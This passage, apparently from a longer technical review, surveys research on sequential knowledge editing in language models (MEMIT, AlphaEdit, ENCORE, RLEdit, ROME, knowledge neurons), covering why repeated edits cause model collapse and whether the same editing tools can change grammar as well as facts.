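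Overlapping keys can also cause less damage if the editor accounts for them. MEMIT's batch formula does this through the term K₁K₁ᵀ, which includes all the new keys. When MEMIT edits one fact at a time, C₀ doesn't include the keys of earlier edits, so the formula gives them no special protection. Adding each new key to C₀ after its edit would give the same final matrix as one batch, provided the target values were the same. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested sequential editors that are equivalent to batch editing. After 10,000 edits, these editors had preserved performance on four benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and linguistic acceptability.

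### Growing weights

Gupta and colleagues measured how far the edited layer's weights had moved from their original values. The distance rose slowly, then jumped at the point of abrupt collapse. They suggest that the rest of the network can no longer use the layer's output, because all the layers learned to work together in their original form.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, studied the norm of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If one layer's weights grow, its output can outweigh what the other layers contribute. The researchers found that editing methods rely on this effect to give the new fact more influence over the answer. The methods also overfit, raising the probability of each new answer more than necessary. The paper's alternative, ENCORE, stops the search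 for each new value early and restrains the norm. It made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's performance on other tasks.

Growth in the weights can also cause further growth. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* points out that larger weights can allow larger keys and corrections. Larger weights may therefore lead to larger edits, which increase the weights further. This loop would produce a long, gradual decline followed by a sudden collapse.

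If growth in the norm of the weights causes the damage, preventing it should help. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to it. This keeps the norm the same, much as rotating a shape keeps its size the same. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept its general abilities much better under this method than under older ones.

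The direction of the change matters as well as its size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) broke the feed-forward matrices of the same Llama model into components, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. The components with the strongest effect were closely tied to general abilities, and sequential editing gradually corrupted them. Editing can harm grammar and reasoning by damaging these shared components, even if the new facts don't use up capacity that those abilities need.

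### Editors that last longer

*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts edits to directions that the old keys don't use. Let K₀ be the matrix of old keys, and let P be a projection that removes every direction in which those keys point, so that PK₀ = 0. The editor applies ΔP instead of Δ, and then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The layer's output for every old key stays the same, however many edits the model receives. If the old keys used every direction, no edit would be possible, so the method would directly test whether the matrix has any free directions. In practice, old keys probably extend slightly into nearly all directions, so an editor has to treat the least-used ones as free. Edits then still change the outputs for old keys somewhat, and larger edits change them more.

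AlphaEdit has not prevented collapse in later tests. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) ran four earlier editors (AlphaEdit, MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT) through 20,877 CounterFact edits. Their scores on general language tasks fell almost to zero, typically within 4,000 edits. The paper's own editor, which uses anchors to control norms, kept most scores stable to the end, though paraphrase recognition declined noticeably. The 20,877 edits contain about 200,000 bits, less than 0.2% of what one matrix in GPT-J could hold.

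In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026), three of five combinations of editor and model scored at about chance (25%) on the MMLU exam questions after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit reduced a Qwen model to 27.5%, while MEMIT left Qwen at 60.5% but reduced a Mistral model to 24.3%. A shortage of capacity in Qwen can't explain why its score collapsed under one editor and not the other. The comparison is not entirely fair to MEMIT, because the experiment estimated the old keys from a smaller sample than MEMIT's designers recommend. The models gave the new answer every time in these runs, so an evaluation that counted only successful edits would have missed the collapse.

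Recent papers on other editors report large numbers of edits without collapse. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes RLEdit, which stayed effective through 15,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested RLEdit and another editor, UltraEdit, for 20,000 edits. Both editors use a technique called lifelong normalization. When the researchers skipped the first half of the sequence, the later edits worked less well. If each edit used up scarce room, skipping the first half should have helped. But the early edits may improve the normalization enough to outweigh any room they took up.

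These results make it likely that most of the damage from older editors comes from flaws in their methods. The added facts may still have displaced something, because the benchmarks sample common abilities, and a model could lose thousands of obscure facts or rare turns of phrase without scoring worse.

### Editing grammar with the tools for facts

If model-editing methods can change grammar in the same way as facts, the two may depend on some of the same mechanisms. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tried to edit grammar with two of these methods.

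One was Dai and colleagues' technique for finding "knowledge neurons". It raises a neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and adds up how strongly the probability of the answer responds along the way:

score = w ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂w at activity γw) dγ

Here *w* is the neuron's normal activity, P is the probability of the answer, and γ runs from 0 to 1. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the method traced the choice between "this/that" and "these/those" to just two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. Both were in the same upper layers as the neurons it found for facts.

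Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to respond to both core grammar and surface statistics. But silencing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural, so most of the decision must depend on other parts of the network. The technique isn't reliable for facts either. In earlier tests, it succeeded for between 1.7% and 47.9% of facts, depending on the model and dataset.

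The paper suggests that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. Their shared location is weak evidence for this, because thousands of neurons in the same layer can do different jobs. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and reasoning in much larger models, although they did not test factual recall.

The researchers used the other method, ROME, to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". ROME had added an exception for one subject rather than changing the rule of agreement, as we would expect from a method that attaches each new value to one key.

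ROME's factual edits were just as narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain".

The exception about "authors" is more relevant to capacity competition than the failure to change the rule, because it shows that a feed-forward matrix can store a quirk of usage in the same form as a fact about a person. Many surface statistics are quirks of this kind, so they could compete with facts for the same weights. The exception doesn't show that ordinary training stores them there, though, because ROME can write an association into a layer that the model would not have used for it.
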